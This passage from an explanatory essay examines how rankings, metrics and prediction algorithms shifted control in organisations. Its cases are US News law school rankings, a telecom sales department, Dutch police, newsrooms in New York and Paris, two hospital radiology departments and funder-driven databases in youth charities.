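Espeland and Sauder found that schools redistributed resources, redefined work and gamed the ranking. Deans told them that spending on marketing had risen dramatically, including on glossy brochures for the people who fill in the reputation survey. Scholarships moved from students with the greatest need to those with the highest scores, because schools could use the money to raise their median test score. Espeland and Sauder's later book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) drew on more than 200 interviews. According to an article from GSRA (2016), admissions staff knew that relying on the LSAT reduced the number of Black and Latino students, whose scores are lower on average. Some thought they had to rely on it anyway, since a lower median might hurt the school's reputation as well as its ranking score.

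That fear may have been exaggerated. *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores* found little or no association between changes in a school's reputation and its median LSAT.

The rankings changed staff's work most clearly in careers offices. Staff who had advised students on what kind of lawyer to become now had to get the employment figure as high as possible, so they tracked down graduates and persuaded them to take any job that counted. One director described counsellors asking graduates whether they could take a job painting nails in a beauty salon until the count was finished. Some schools also gave admissions directors a target LSAT score, usually higher than the year before.

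Gaming means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. In 2002 Dale Whitman, acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several methods. Schools encouraged hopeless applications, as in the example above, and temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates. They also kept the first-year class small and selective, then filled the empty seats with good transfer students. Espeland and Sauder found schools moving applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula ignored at the time. According to *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, two well-known ways of gaming the median appeared to work. The paper also compares the competition to an arms race, because a school gains nothing from a higher median if its rivals raise theirs by the same amount.

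These changes pass the test of moving money and time away from unmeasured work. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes largely from interviews with administrators, without audits of the schools' budgets. Applications also fell sharply between 1996 and 2000, which may well have led schools to advertise more and offer larger discounts even without the rankings. But only the ranking formula explains why schools would solicit applications from people they intended to reject, or hire graduates just in time for a count.

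It is less clear that people came to mistake a high rank for the purpose of a law school. Admissions deans called the rankings "evil" while doing whatever would raise their own school's rank. One dean told Sauder and Lancaster that he wanted a better rank because it would bring better students, and so more opportunities for them. He still treated rank as a means, even if he spent money much as a dean who valued rank for its own sake would.

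### Why schools could not ignore the ranking

Organisations often respond to an unwelcome measure by decoupling, which means keeping their everyday work separate from it. Law schools had good reason to try this. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants about the rankings, yet most of those schools kept adjusting their admissions and budgets to the rankings.

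In *The Discipline of Rankings* (American Sociological Review, 2009), Sauder and Espeland analyse law school rankings using the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of *discipline*, in which people under observation come to regulate themselves. One part of discipline is surveillance. Anyone can check a school's rank at any time, so a dean cannot satisfy outsiders with an annual report and then carry on as before. The other part is normalisation, which means judging everyone by their distance from a common standard, so that a school with an unusual mission looks like a worse version of Yale.

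Sauder and Espeland argue that outside enforcement only partly explains the ranking's influence, because members of the schools also absorbed the pressure themselves. Anxiety about falling made them attentive to small changes. The ranking also attracted administrators who thought they could manipulate it, and it drew in even its critics, who had to study the formula in detail to oppose it. This plausibly explains why people who despised the measure organised their work around it, but internalised pressure is hard to distinguish from prudence. Deans described trustees, alumni and university presidents who wanted to know why they should give money to a school that was falling, and a dean could give in to them without internalising anything.

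Sauder found many of the same problems in business schools, but several magazines rank those schools, which seemed to relieve the pressure to conform to any one ranking. A school that does badly on one list can advertise its place on another.

### Who gained control, and whether skill explains it

Admissions deans gained authority over professors. GSRA reports that one dean told a faculty committee member he would not reject anyone above a certain LSAT score, because he needed such applicants "to keep the numbers up". Faculty members heard another say he did not care what the committee thought. At one top school the dean chose committee members who would admit people mainly on their test scores, although the school had never adopted this policy.

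All of this took very little technical skill, since anybody can find the median of a list of test scores. The formula was also easy to reconstruct. Sauder and Lancaster could explain more than 98 per cent of the variation in the top schools' scores with an ordinary regression on figures that the magazine printed. The admissions deans gained influence because they were responsible for a number that their superiors cared about. Crozier's theory fits this better than the claim about technically skilled members does, because the admissions dean was the person who could reduce the uncertainty over next year's median.

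Careers staff also handled an important number, but they probably did not gain much control. Their work became more important to the school, while they lost some freedom to decide what good careers advice was. Deans also had mixed results. They could use the ranking to overrule professors, but presidents and trustees could use it against them. A fall in rank could threaten an administrator's job.

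U.S. News gained the most control, although it had no formal authority over any law school. Its staff gave library books a small weight and reputation a large one, and schools changed their budgets to match. The magazine has also kept some of its method private, including, according to TaxProf Blog, the weights it gives to 45 types of job. Schools could still limit its control by finding new ways around each rule, which Sauder called "a continual game".

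Admissions committees did lose deliberation. Their professors had considered whether an applicant would make a good lawyer, and now found the matter decided by a test score. Applicants had much less to lose, because before 1990 they relied on acquaintances, university advisers and a few guidebooks. One of the few deans who liked the rankings said that a dean used to be able to "pontificate" about his programme, and that it was now harder to deceive people. The law professor Russell Korobkin defended the rankings on different grounds, arguing that their accuracy hardly matters as long as they bring the best students and the best employers to the same schools. This is a good argument for having some common list, but it leaves open what a school should give up to move up the list.

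### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News. Harvard announced the same that day, and several other leading schools followed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking formula favoured scholarships for high scores over help for students in need, and that it treated graduates on Yale-funded public-interest fellowships as practically unemployed.

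The magazine continued to rank the boycotting schools, because the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, publishes much of the necessary data. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's law school tied for fourth place in the 2026 ranking, in the fourth year after it announced its withdrawal. Most schools still cooperate, and FindLaw reports that 157 of almost 200 confirmed or corrected their data for that ranking.

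But U.S. News did rewrite the formula. It now gives much less weight to reputation and entry scores, and more than half of the total weight is on whether graduates find work and pass the bar examination, which licenses them to practise (Above the Law, 2026; for library resources, TaxProf Blog, 2026).

| Component | Earlier weight (%) | 2026 weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40 | 25 |
| LSAT, grades and acceptance rate | 25 | 10 |
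| Employment and bar examination | 20 | 58 |
| Resources | 15 | 7 |

The new formula also gives full credit for some of the fellowships in Yale's complaint. According to TaxProf Blog, a school-funded job now counts in full if it is full-time and long-term and requires a law degree or admission to the bar. Graduates who go on to further study also count in full.

The boycott therefore had some influence on the measure, but the schools remained subject to it. The schools that led the boycott had the least to fear from losing a few places, and a school near the bottom would have had far less effect by leaving.

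The three changes from the earlier example show how the incentives have moved. Raising the LSAT component by ten marks now adds 0.5 to the total instead of 1.25, and the trick with hopeless applicants adds only 0.1. Ten marks on employment add 3.3 instead of 2, because employment now has a weight of 33 per cent. A few weeks of work for unemployed graduates no longer earns full credit, but a long fellowship can. A rich school could pay for ten such fellowships, but it would need to do so two years running to get the whole benefit, because the magazine averages two graduating classes. The graduates would at least have proper legal jobs, a better result than the old trick produced.

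The order at the top has become less stable. In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone, and Yale fell from the top for the first time since the rankings began (Bloomberg Law, *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*, 2026). The columnist David Lat told Bloomberg Law that a drop of even one place can affect a school's brand.

Recent research on applicants gives less reason for concern. Frye and Ryan's *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* compares changes in schools' ranks with changes in applicants' preferences the following year. It finds at best a very weak relationship, with the two often moving slightly in opposite directions. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) describes a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, which found that applicants care about rank at the very top (Harvard, Stanford and Yale) but much less below that.

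These findings are closer to Sauder and Lancaster's than they seem. Nineteen applications per place in the rankings was only about 1 per cent of what a school like Wisconsin received, so small movements never had much effect on applicants. Frye and Ryan conclude that law schools can safely ignore the rankings because their customers don't care about them. That advice would be sound if deans had to satisfy only applicants, but the deans interviewed also worried about trustees, donors and employers, whose reactions do not show up in data on applicants' preferences.

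## Prediction models in a telecom company's sales department

In the sales department of a large telecommunications company, data scientists introduced algorithms to predict where the next sales to business customers would come from. Technical skill mattered more here than in law schools, where admissions deans gained authority from a median that anybody could work out. The company later reorganised its selling around the predictions, and its account managers lost their jobs. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2020) argues that the account managers helped cause this by pretending to use the algorithms.

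The fieldwork lasted two years. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016), an earlier paper on how the account managers kept their records, reports 77 interviews and 21 observations totalling 85 hours. Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), treats the record-keeping and the pretence as parts of one study. The observations are important because staff who pretend to their managers may also pretend to an interviewer. But 85 hours over two years is only about three and a half hours a month, so much of the evidence is still what people said about their work.

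### How the account managers worked before

About 100 account managers sold the company's services to other businesses. *Wrenching changes* (2020), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the research, reports that they often had lunch with their contacts, took them to sporting events and kept track of their family lives. People in the department called this "farming". A friendly contact might buy nothing for a year and then mention a plan to open a second office, which would need new lines.

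The department also relied heavily on standard figures. Account managers had yearly sales targets, with a bonus for reaching them, and recorded every sales opportunity in a customer database. The database multiplied each opportunity's value by a percentage that rose as the sale came closer: 20 per cent for a "suspect", 40 for a "lead", 60 for a "prospect", 80 for a "hot prospect" and 100 for a customer. A lead worth €1 million therefore added €400,000 to the forecast.

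Pachidi and colleagues found that account managers often entered false values. Someone with a million-euro lead might record it as €100,000, so that it added only €40,000 to the forecast and attracted no questions from managers or from colleagues who wanted a share of the deal. They could restore the true value once work on the offer began. A rule also required a lead for every customer in every product line, and a report listed the gaps. Account managers could close a gap by entering a fake lead worth one euro, after which, one explained, "you're off the hook". The fake lead added only 40 cents to the forecast.

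Targets gave account managers another reason to adjust the figures. The company based each target on how much their customers might spend, so account managers benefited from a low estimate when management was setting targets and from a high one when management wanted to see plenty of future business. One account manager said that the amount of money in the pipeline was huge but very little of it was real.

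This was a form of decoupling, and it suited the account managers. A manager of sales intelligence told the researchers that salespeople and their immediate managers used private lists with the real data for their discussions, and put other data into the system to keep headquarters from bothering them. Some people in the company therefore did deliberate about customers before the algorithms arrived, but without headquarters. By then, the account managers also had years of practice at entering the data a system required while working in their own way.

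### What the models changed

The data scientists, who were unfamiliar with selling, wanted the company to manage sales with a model built from large sets of historical data. Such a model typically identifies features that past buyers shared, such as size or contract age, and uses them to estimate how likely each current customer is to buy a particular product. Sales staff can start with the customers with the highest estimates. Because the model applies the same rules to every customer, staff can compare the estimate for a firm that an account manager has known for ten years with the estimate for a firm nobody has visited.

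Pachidi and colleagues describe what followed as a change in the department's *regime of knowing*. The term refers to a workplace's shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who may decide on it, and all three changed in the department.

| Part of the regime | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What was worth knowing about a customer | Its needs and plans, and the people who worked there | What it would probably buy, judging by past data |
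| How to find it out | Personal contact over a long time | Running a model on large data sets |
| Who decided | Account managers, from their knowledge of the customer | Management, relying on the data scientists' models |

A change of regime is harder to resist than a new piece of software because the parts of a regime depend on one another. If the only thing worth knowing about a customer is a probability calculated from old records, then having lunch with the customer is a poor way to learn it, and the salesperson who does so has no special claim to decide what to offer.

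*Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) reports that the two groups disagreed deeply about what kind of information mattered and could not combine their ways of working. Each side had reasonable arguments. *Organizational intelligence in the digital age* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2018) uses an imaginary telecom company to show what algorithms can miss, such as a customer's plan to expand to a new site. In the same example, an account manager ignores a prediction because he would have to call a customer he is not on friendly terms with. A model's predictions are not affected by this reluctance, so they might reveal sales that an account manager would miss.

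The company could in principle have combined the models with its account managers' knowledge, since the database already had room for a note that a customer was expanding. But the account managers were the people who heard about such expansions, and the company lost this source when it dismissed them. The false entries could also have affected the models. Invoices were hard to falsify, so a model built on them would have had much more reliable data than one built on leads, which included entries of one euro.

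### How pretending to comply ended the old practice

The account managers claimed to be finding sales opportunities with the algorithms, but kept selling through their contacts. Pachidi and colleagues call this pretended compliance *symbolic conformity*. Pachidi told Cambridge Judge Business School that it is common when an organisation introduces a new system or performance indicator, because people have no time to question the change or do not want to look like bad colleagues.

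The data scientists responded with *symbolic advocacy*, which means presenting a change in its best light. They hid how little the account managers used the algorithms and called the new approach a great success. Management believed them and adopted the algorithms in full, which made the account managers redundant.

Researchers generally think symbolic conformity lets people keep working in their own way. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, cites a study of pharmacists who developed so many workarounds for a dispensing system that they could eventually do without it. The same tactic failed in the telecom company because management was judging whether the algorithms worked, and the account managers were supplying false evidence that they did.

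Suppose the account managers close 100 deals in three months, 90 through their own contacts and 10 because of a prediction, but they credit predictions with 80. Management will expect to keep 80 deals if the account managers stop using their contacts, when it can count on only 10. The algorithms will appear more successful when the account managers are better at selling through their contacts.

Even an account manager who foresaw this had a reason to keep pretending. If one person in 100 admitted to ignoring the algorithms, that person would face awkward questions and management's overall impression would hardly change. The data scientists' announcements probably made honesty even harder, since anyone who rejected a successful method would look obstinate. Pachidi and colleagues found that the two kinds of symbolic action reinforced each other, because the pretence made the advocacy possible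 and the advocacy encouraged more pretence.

Management could have avoided crediting the algorithms with higher sales by comparing the account managers who were supposed to use them with a similar group who were not. Both groups would really have been selling through their contacts, so their results would have been about the same. Management would still not have known how well the algorithms worked when people followed them. The researchers saw no real evidence that the new way of selling was more effective than the old one, but they did not show that it was less effective either.

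Management may have wanted to dismiss the 100 people whatever the data scientists said, because doing so saved a lot of money. Pachidi and Huysman note that people sometimes decide on an action first and then choose figures to justify it. If that happened here, the pretence made the decision easier to defend but did not cause it. The researchers think the pretence contributed significantly, and their two years of fieldwork make that judgement worth taking seriously. But they could not compare the department with a similar one where the account managers had objected openly, so it remains possible that open objection would not have saved the jobs.

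The data scientists' gain in power supports the claim about control more directly than anything in the dam or law school cases. In Crozier's terms, the account managers had power because they dealt with the uncertainty about what customers would do next. The data scientists took over that role by persuading management that a model could predict what customers would do, before anyone had shown that it could. Their authority therefore came partly from a reputation for skill, and it was limited because management still made the decision to reorganise.

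There is less evidence of goal displacement. The company wanted revenue before the algorithms and presumably wanted it afterwards, and the account managers were already working to targets. But the company did move posts away from building relationships, which the database had never measured well, and the claim predicts this kind of shift.

By pretending to comply, the account managers gave management little reason to ask about their objections. Management could have understood these objections, for example that it was valuable to hear about a customer's plans early. At Fort McDowell, by contrast, the Yavapai stated their objections, but the procedure could not represent them.

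### Police officers who interpreted an algorithm

People can gain authority from a prediction model they did not build. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva reached this conclusion in *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (2022), a 31-month ethnography of the Dutch police, who had introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime incidents. Such an algorithm derives its rules from past data, so it can be very hard to explain a particular prediction. The police assigned a group of intelligence officers to translate the algorithm's output for police managers.

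Waardenburg distinguishes three roles the officers played: messenger, interpreter and curator. A messenger passes the predictions on, an interpreter also explains what they might mean, and a curator selects what other people will see. Waardenburg describes the officers as influential curators. Suppose the algorithm marks twenty neighbourhoods as likely to have burglaries and the police have enough patrols for five. An officer who tells the managers about only the five he finds plausible has largely decided where the patrols will go, even though a manager gives the order.

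The officers only needed to understand the predictions a little better than the managers did, which is the point of the proverb in the study's title. Crozier's argument about experts implies that they would lose this advantage once the developers made the algorithm easier to understand or the managers learned to read its output.

The telecom company stopped relying on its account managers' knowledge of customers, whereas the police added intelligence officers whose judgement affected how police managers used the predictions. The intelligence officers had this influence possibly because they had an official task between the algorithm and the decision. The account managers might have kept more influence if the company had asked them to check the predictions against what they knew of their customers, although they would then have had to admit which predictions they ignored.

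Waardenburg also found that police officers on the street sometimes avoided work or departed from protocol because they anticipated the data entry that would follow. Like the one-euro leads, this reaction to measurement can make the records less accurate before any data scientist or intelligence officer sees them.

Long fieldwork in one company and one police force can show that control may pass to technical staff or to interpreters, and how this happens, but not how often. The result may depend on the type of organisation, even among companies that sell to other businesses. In *On the difficulty of using algorithms to replace managers in decision making*, Ahola and Luoma (2026) argue from a modelling study that the benefits of algorithmic decisions depend on how managers already decide, what special treatment they can offer customers and the mix of customers. These conditions can combine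 to limit what a company gains from an algorithm, however accurate it is.

At the telecom company, two account managers shared 250 to 300 smaller customers, while a colleague had only 15 to 20 large ones. Account managers cannot have regular lunches with 300 customers, and a large group of similar firms provides more past cases for training a model. The argument for relying on predictions was therefore probably much stronger for the smaller customers than for the large ones, which account managers visited often and worked with on projects.

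## Click counts in two newsrooms and scanners in two hospitals

The telecom study covered a single sales department. Comparing two workplaces that adopt the same tool makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from that of the setting. If the tool alone determines who gains control, both workplaces should change in the same way. *Counting Clicks* (2018), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, compares an American and a French news website that used similar software to count their readers. *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), by Stephen Barley, compares two hospital radiology departments that installed identical scanners.

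### How the two newsrooms used the numbers

During the 2010s, web journalists began to use software that tracks readers' behaviour in real time. According to *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020), the data include page views, social media figures, the time readers spend on a page and the sites they came from. Most newsrooms use the data to arrange the home page or choose headlines. For example, an editor can rewrite the headline of a little-read story and soon see whether more people click on it.

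The software puts very different articles on one scale. Suppose a reporter spends three weeks on a court case and gets 8,000 page views, while a colleague spends an hour on a film star's divorce and gets 40,000. An editor could once call the court case the more important story without anyone knowing how few people had read it. Now the software shows that the divorce story got five times as many views. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, it also earns $200, compared with $40 for the court case. Christin told Stanford News (2018) that comparing articles by clicks changes the hierarchies between journalists within a newsroom.

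One of the websites was in New York and the other in Paris. Christin's book *Metrics at Work* (2020) draws on four years of fieldwork in American and French web newsrooms and more than a hundred interviews. In an article for LSE (2015), she says she shadowed journalists and editors at work, listened to their remarks about traffic and then interviewed them repeatedly. She also read emails and archives.

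In New York, editors relied heavily on click counts and often set traffic goals, according to a summary in The Society Pages. Staff writers paid less attention to the numbers and did not let them affect how they saw themselves as journalists. In Paris, editors gave the numbers less importance, and some thought that relying on them too much interfered with journalistic integrity. But the Paris writers watched their articles' popularity closely, and some said the figures affected their mood or their decisions about what to report.

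In the American newsroom, the pressure came from editors, who used the count to manage, and writers could treat it as the editors' business. The French writers put the pressure on themselves, even though their editors distrusted the number. The French writers resemble the law school deans who organised their work around a ranking they despised, although the deans also had trustees and university presidents asking about it.

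The French writers' remarks about their reporting decisions are the best evidence here that goals changed, but remarks from a few writers do not show how much the coverage changed.

### Two histories of journalism

Christin attributes the difference to the history of journalism in each country. American journalists built a profession around objectivity, and American newspapers traditionally kept advertising staff apart from reporters. A writer trained in that tradition can leave traffic to management and judge an article by what other journalists think of it. French journalism remained closer to politics and literature, and its writers expected to influence public debate, so they may take a low click count as a sign that nobody is listening.

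This explanation fits what Christin saw, but one website in each country is not enough to separate French journalism from the habits of a particular Paris office. Her later work names three features that affect how newsrooms use the software. The division of labour between editors and writers partly determines who is responsible for traffic, and prestige affects how well journalists can protect their editorial ambitions. The third feature is how journalists imagine their audience. In some newsrooms they dismissed the counts as "vanity metrics", while in others they welcomed them as a kind of democratic feedback. Of the three, this is probably the feature that national history explains best. Prestige and the division of labour vary a good deal within one country, so two New York newsrooms might differ as much as New York and Paris did.

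Managers can also change the outcome. Christin (2014) noted that many publications were introducing bonuses based on traffic, and argued that no single way of handling metrics suits every newsroom. A bonus for page views would give the New York writers a reason to stop ignoring traffic. The same bonus might mostly make the Paris writers more anxious, since they already watched the count.

A newsroom also chooses who can see the traffic report. If only editors can open it, writers cannot fixate on it, but they also cannot check an editor's claim that nobody read their last article. Restricting access would therefore give editors more authority, even if the software stayed the same.

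Anybody can read a page-view count, so the newsrooms are weak evidence on whether skill at reading the data gives people control. Barley's hospitals are better evidence. Christin cites his study as a precedent for her approach.

### Two departments learn to use the same scanner

A CT scanner uses X-rays and a computer to produce cross-sectional images of the body for diagnosis. Barley's study can show what happens to authority when operating a machine takes skills that senior people may lack. It cannot show whether an organisation's goals shift toward a measure, because neither hospital used the images to score staff.

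Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, while technologists operate the machines that make them. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* that these two kinds of knowledge were easy to separate in ordinary X-ray work. The CT scanner made them harder to separate. Radiologists still had the higher rank and could decide whether to attend a scan and who would carry it out.

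Barley studied two hospitals in Massachusetts, which he called Suburban and Urban. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, he began months before the scanners arrived, so he knew how people had worked without them. He then observed staff for nearly nine months after scanning began and sorted their exchanges into recurring patterns, or *scripts*. In "direction giving", for example, a radiologist tells a technologist what to do, usually without giving a reason. Barley also tracked what percentage of operational decisions, meaning decisions about how to run a scan, the doctors made over time.

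The hospitals had the same machine but staffed it differently, as Black and colleagues set out.

| Department and period | Radiologists with CT experience | Technologists with CT experience | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban, first three weeks | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | Together |
| Suburban, afterwards | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 at launch | Technologists ran the scans alone |
| Urban, first 15 weeks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Radiologists directed or ran the scans |
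| Urban, afterwards | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Together, with radiologists present |

At Suburban, the technologists explained what they were doing before anyone asked, and the radiologist confirmed that it was right. He told them what he wanted and often why. As they proved competent, he left more to them, and by the end of the third week he and the technologists were solving problems together.

Then five radiologists who had never worked with CT began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists had to teach them, and did it discreetly. Some radiologists asked the technologists what an image showed, which reversed the normal roles, and some blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment. The radiologists were not used to looking ignorant in front of them and were afraid of making a serious mistake. They became hostile and withdrew to their office, and the technologists went on making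 the routine decisions without them.

At Urban, the two radiologists knew the scanner but the eight technologists did not. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted their own earlier orders and sometimes took over the controls. This looked arbitrary to the technologists, so they waited to be told what to do. The radiologists concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn, and controlled them more tightly.

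After four weeks the radiologists tried staying in their office to make the technologists more independent. But the technologists had seen no method in the radiologists' orders that they could apply themselves, so they kept coming to the office to ask. The radiologists answered with scorn, and after two more weeks they went back to the scanner. The pattern changed only in the sixteenth week, when the department transferred out the four technologists whom the radiologists thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT. These new radiologists asked the technologists for help, and the two groups began to direct each other. But the radiologists stayed in the room and kept more of their authority than Suburban's radiologists did.

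### Why skill gave technologists more control at Suburban

Doctors at both hospitals retreated to their office. Suburban's technologists could run the scanner without them and gained autonomy, while Urban's could not and became more visibly dependent. The outcome depended on how much the technologists knew compared with the doctors they worked with. An order to let junior staff decide apparently achieves little if nobody has taught them how.

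Crozier's maintenance workers had power because nobody else could repair the machines. Suburban's technologists were in nearly the same position once the inexperienced radiologists arrived. Urban's technologists had the same job title and scanner, but the radiologists there could run the scanner themselves, so they did not depend on the technologists.

Black and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a difference could feed on itself. In the model, technologists carry out the procedures they know, and doctors carry out those that only doctors know. The two groups divide the procedures that neither has mastered according to how much each already knows. In a simplified version of the rule, the doctors' share of these new procedures is

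D / (D + T)

where *D* is the doctors' knowledge of how to operate the scanner and *T* is the technologists'. Suppose there are 100 procedures. The doctors know 40 and the technologists know 10 of the same 40, which leaves 60 that nobody knows. The doctors take four-fifths of these, or 48, and the technologists take 12. Altogether the doctors decide on 78 procedures and the technologists on 22. If people master whatever they carry out, the doctors' lead grows from 30 procedures to 66. The full model also includes a mild bias toward the more skilled group.

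The model helps explain Urban's first months, when the technologists could not catch up because the doctors did most of the work they needed to learn from. But Black and colleagues built the model from Barley's findings and adjusted it until it behaved similarly, so it is not an independent test of the explanation. A third hospital with a different mix of staff would be a better test.

Barley described Suburban as the more decentralised department because its doctors gave up more of the scanning decisions. Black and colleagues distinguish *collaboration*, in which doctors and technologists both learn, from *occupational separation*, in which each group keeps to its own work. The doctors' share of decisions can fall in either case, so the more decentralised department is not necessarily the better one. In Suburban's later months, the doctors learned little about the scanner, and the technologists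 made images without learning how the images contributed to a diagnosis. The model by Black and colleagues suggests that a department benefits soonest from a new machine when the two groups are balanced in their skill at operating it.

The technologists' gains were also limited. No certificate in CT work existed yet, and they had no formal way to learn diagnosis. Even at Suburban, they had authority over how to produce an image, but the doctors still decided what it meant for the patient. The telecom company's data scientists gained more authority, since management let their models replace the account managers' judgement about customers.

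### Did the same tool really lead to different results?

When Hunter (2010) reanalysed Barley's data in *Same technology, different outcome?*, the two departments no longer differed in how fast they decentralised or in how many phases they went through. Barley had fitted straight lines to the doctors' share of decisions. Hunter used curves, allowed for fewer separate phases and applied an arcsine transformation, a standard adjustment for percentages. The transformation gives more weight to changes near 0 or 100 per cent, where percentages tend to vary less by chance. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent, for example, counts for nearly twice as much as a fall from 55 to 50.

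This is a serious objection to the claim that the hospitals diverged more and more over time, but it is less damaging to the rest of the study. Two departments can decentralise at the same rate while doctors in one of them keep more authority throughout. The new regression also does not explain away the differences in how people treated each other, such as secret teaching at one hospital and orders without reasons at the other. But Barley chose and labelled those scripts himself, so they do not fully replace the statistical evidence. Such disputes would be easier to settle if researchers followed Hunter's advice and stated in advance what will count as a "different" outcome.

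*Metrics at Work* also reports many similarities among the media groups Christin studied. In both New York and Paris, someone in the newsroom began to care about click counts, which print journalists never had. In both hospitals, technologists eventually made more of the scanning decisions than in the first weeks. Someone who thinks the tool causes the change could fairly say that the setting affected only the details.

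The reply is right that the tools mattered. Without the software, the Paris writers would have had no live count to worry about, and without the scanner, Suburban's radiologists would not have needed lessons from their technologists. But who gains and who loses also matters when the question is about control. A hospital director who knew only that a scanner was coming could not have predicted whether technologists would soon be running it alone, but could have made a better guess after learning who had used one before.

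The same tool can move control in different directions, so an explanation has to cover who had the necessary skill when it arrived, who already had the rank to ignore or overrule others, and who could see the display or use the controls. Four workplaces are too few to show which of these matters most. Staffing was probably the easiest to change, since Urban's technologists gained a larger say within weeks of a new rota, after the radiologists had tried for months to make them independent and failed.

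## Shared databases in charities and a city building department

In both hospitals, the people who gained or lost control worked in the same department. A charity's records also matter to the foundations and government offices that fund it, which want to know what their money achieved. Charities therefore depend on an outsider's measure, as law schools do, but the funders also pay the wages of the charity's staff.

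*Disempowered by Data* (Bopp, Harmon and Voida, 2017) uses interviews to study how charities and social enterprises (businesses with a social aim) work with data. It describes a *cycle of disempowerment*, which AMT Lab's *Data Cultures Part II* (2024), an article for arts managers, sets out in three stages. First, a charity loses autonomy over what it collects, because its grant reports require certain figures whether or not these help it run its services. In the second stage, *data drift*, staff gather information mainly to satisfy funders and less to find out whether their work does any good. In the third, *fragmentation*, staff end up with several homemade databases that do not match, because each funder wants something different.

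Suppose a youth club has two funders. One wants to know how many members are aged 10 to 14 and how many are 15 to 19, while the other wants the number under 13. The age bands on the first funder's form don't show how many members are under 13, so a worker keeps another list. Each funder gets a standardised measure that it can compare across all the clubs it supports, but the club has two sets of records that it cannot combine. A single database of birth dates would provide both figures if the club had somebody to design it.

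*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) draws on Bopp and colleagues to argue that conflicting interests can inadvertently erode an organisation's autonomy. Fink and VeLure Roholt, in *Surfacing Human Service Organizations' Data Use Practices*, explain why the loss can continue. Front-line workers, clients and some managers have no part in decisions about data, so nobody hears from them how the data affect services. Later decisions rely on the same data and may weaken staff and clients further.

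Funders had power over the people they paid long before charities kept databases. AMT Lab cites an analysis of Belgian artists' applications for government grants between 1965 and 2012. As the grant-making bodies became more standardised, artists relied less on aesthetic arguments and more on economic, social and political ones. The applications are unusually direct evidence of a change in the reasons artists gave, but standardisation may not have caused it by itself, because officials had also begun to see artists as social and political agents.

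### From a funder's database to a trainee's week

Between 2016 and 2019, Fink and VeLure Roholt studied youth organisations, mainly in the American Midwest. They observed three organisations while helping with their programmes, interviewed staff there and elsewhere, and held a focus group with young people. The organisations' yearly budgets ranged from $70,000 to several million dollars.

One organisation had a database that its staff liked and that held more information than its funder's. The funder still required it to record its young people in the funder's database too. A clerical trainee retyped the records, which took 30 per cent of her time, or 12 hours a week. Staff could look things up in the funder's database but had no reason to, since they already had the information. The employee who described the arrangement did not know exactly what the funder did with the information.

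The trainee's hours may not have been taken from work with young people, but another grant did affect that work. The federal money came through the state and the city, and staff had to record follow-ups after 30 and 90 days. The manager in charge said that this was "not how you have relationships with youth". A youth worker might otherwise ring a boy in the week he stops coming, but the grant counts the follow-up made on a fixed date. The manager also described proposing what staff knew to be best practice. The city thought it might be allowed, but the state refused.

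Fink and VeLure Roholt conclude that organisations had to change how they worked, and that funders and others often pushed them to change the focus of their work as well. The evidence that staff spent their time differently is stronger than the evidence that the purpose of their work changed, because most staff still knew what they thought the work was for and resented the figures that got in the way of it.

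Funders caused only some of the excess data collection. At one organisation, each programme had its own goals and its own way of measuring them, and staff kept adding questions. The associate director said young people had to answer 100 questions at the end of the year when 25 would have been enough. Staff elsewhere saved data with no plan for using it, in case they ever had to justify their work.

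### Whose questions the data answer

Shared databases have spread partly through *collective impact*, an approach in which organisations in one region track the same measures of a social problem. Funders pay for systems that let the organisations share records, so each can see more about a client. *Collaboration by Mandate* (2026), a study of American homelessness services, reports that funders often tie financial incentives to participation and reporting in such systems, and that organisations spend scarce resources on compliance as a result.

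Two organisations in the youth study largely avoided standardised data collection. One collected attendance figures only for its funders and otherwise judged its programmes through long conversations with staff. The other, which was fairly small, accepted only private donations without conditions, so it did not have to report data to anyone. Both could probably have raised more money by collecting more data, but they did not want to change the character of their programmes. Their example suggests that much of the demand for data comes from funding conditions rather than from youth work itself. But small organisations whose staff know every child well may also need fewer records.

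The questions in a shared system can come from a funder, an organisation's own leaders or the company that built the database. At one organisation, a common questionnaire on social and emotional skills gave a youth worker a list of 15 children and the skill each needed to improve. Staff objected that many of the questions were irrelevant to immigrants' children living in subsidised housing. Some of these questionnaires are hard to argue against because they have been statistically tested for decades. A questionnaire can pass such tests on the general population and still suit a particular group badly, but the staff's complaints are not enough to show that this one did. Someone would have to check whether the scores predicted anything useful for those children.

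In other cases, staff had no suitable measure. An employee at an organisation that taught financial literacy expected it to end up reporting how many young people had attended its classes. Attendance is easy to count, but it doesn't measure whether they learned to manage money.

Data also helped some organisations with their own questions. One tracked the attendance of homeless children to see whether something was keeping them away. At another, young people reviewing the figures asked why the programme served no Latina girls. It was much rarer for young people to help choose what to count, and most of the staff interviewed had never considered asking them.

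### Permits and inspections on one system

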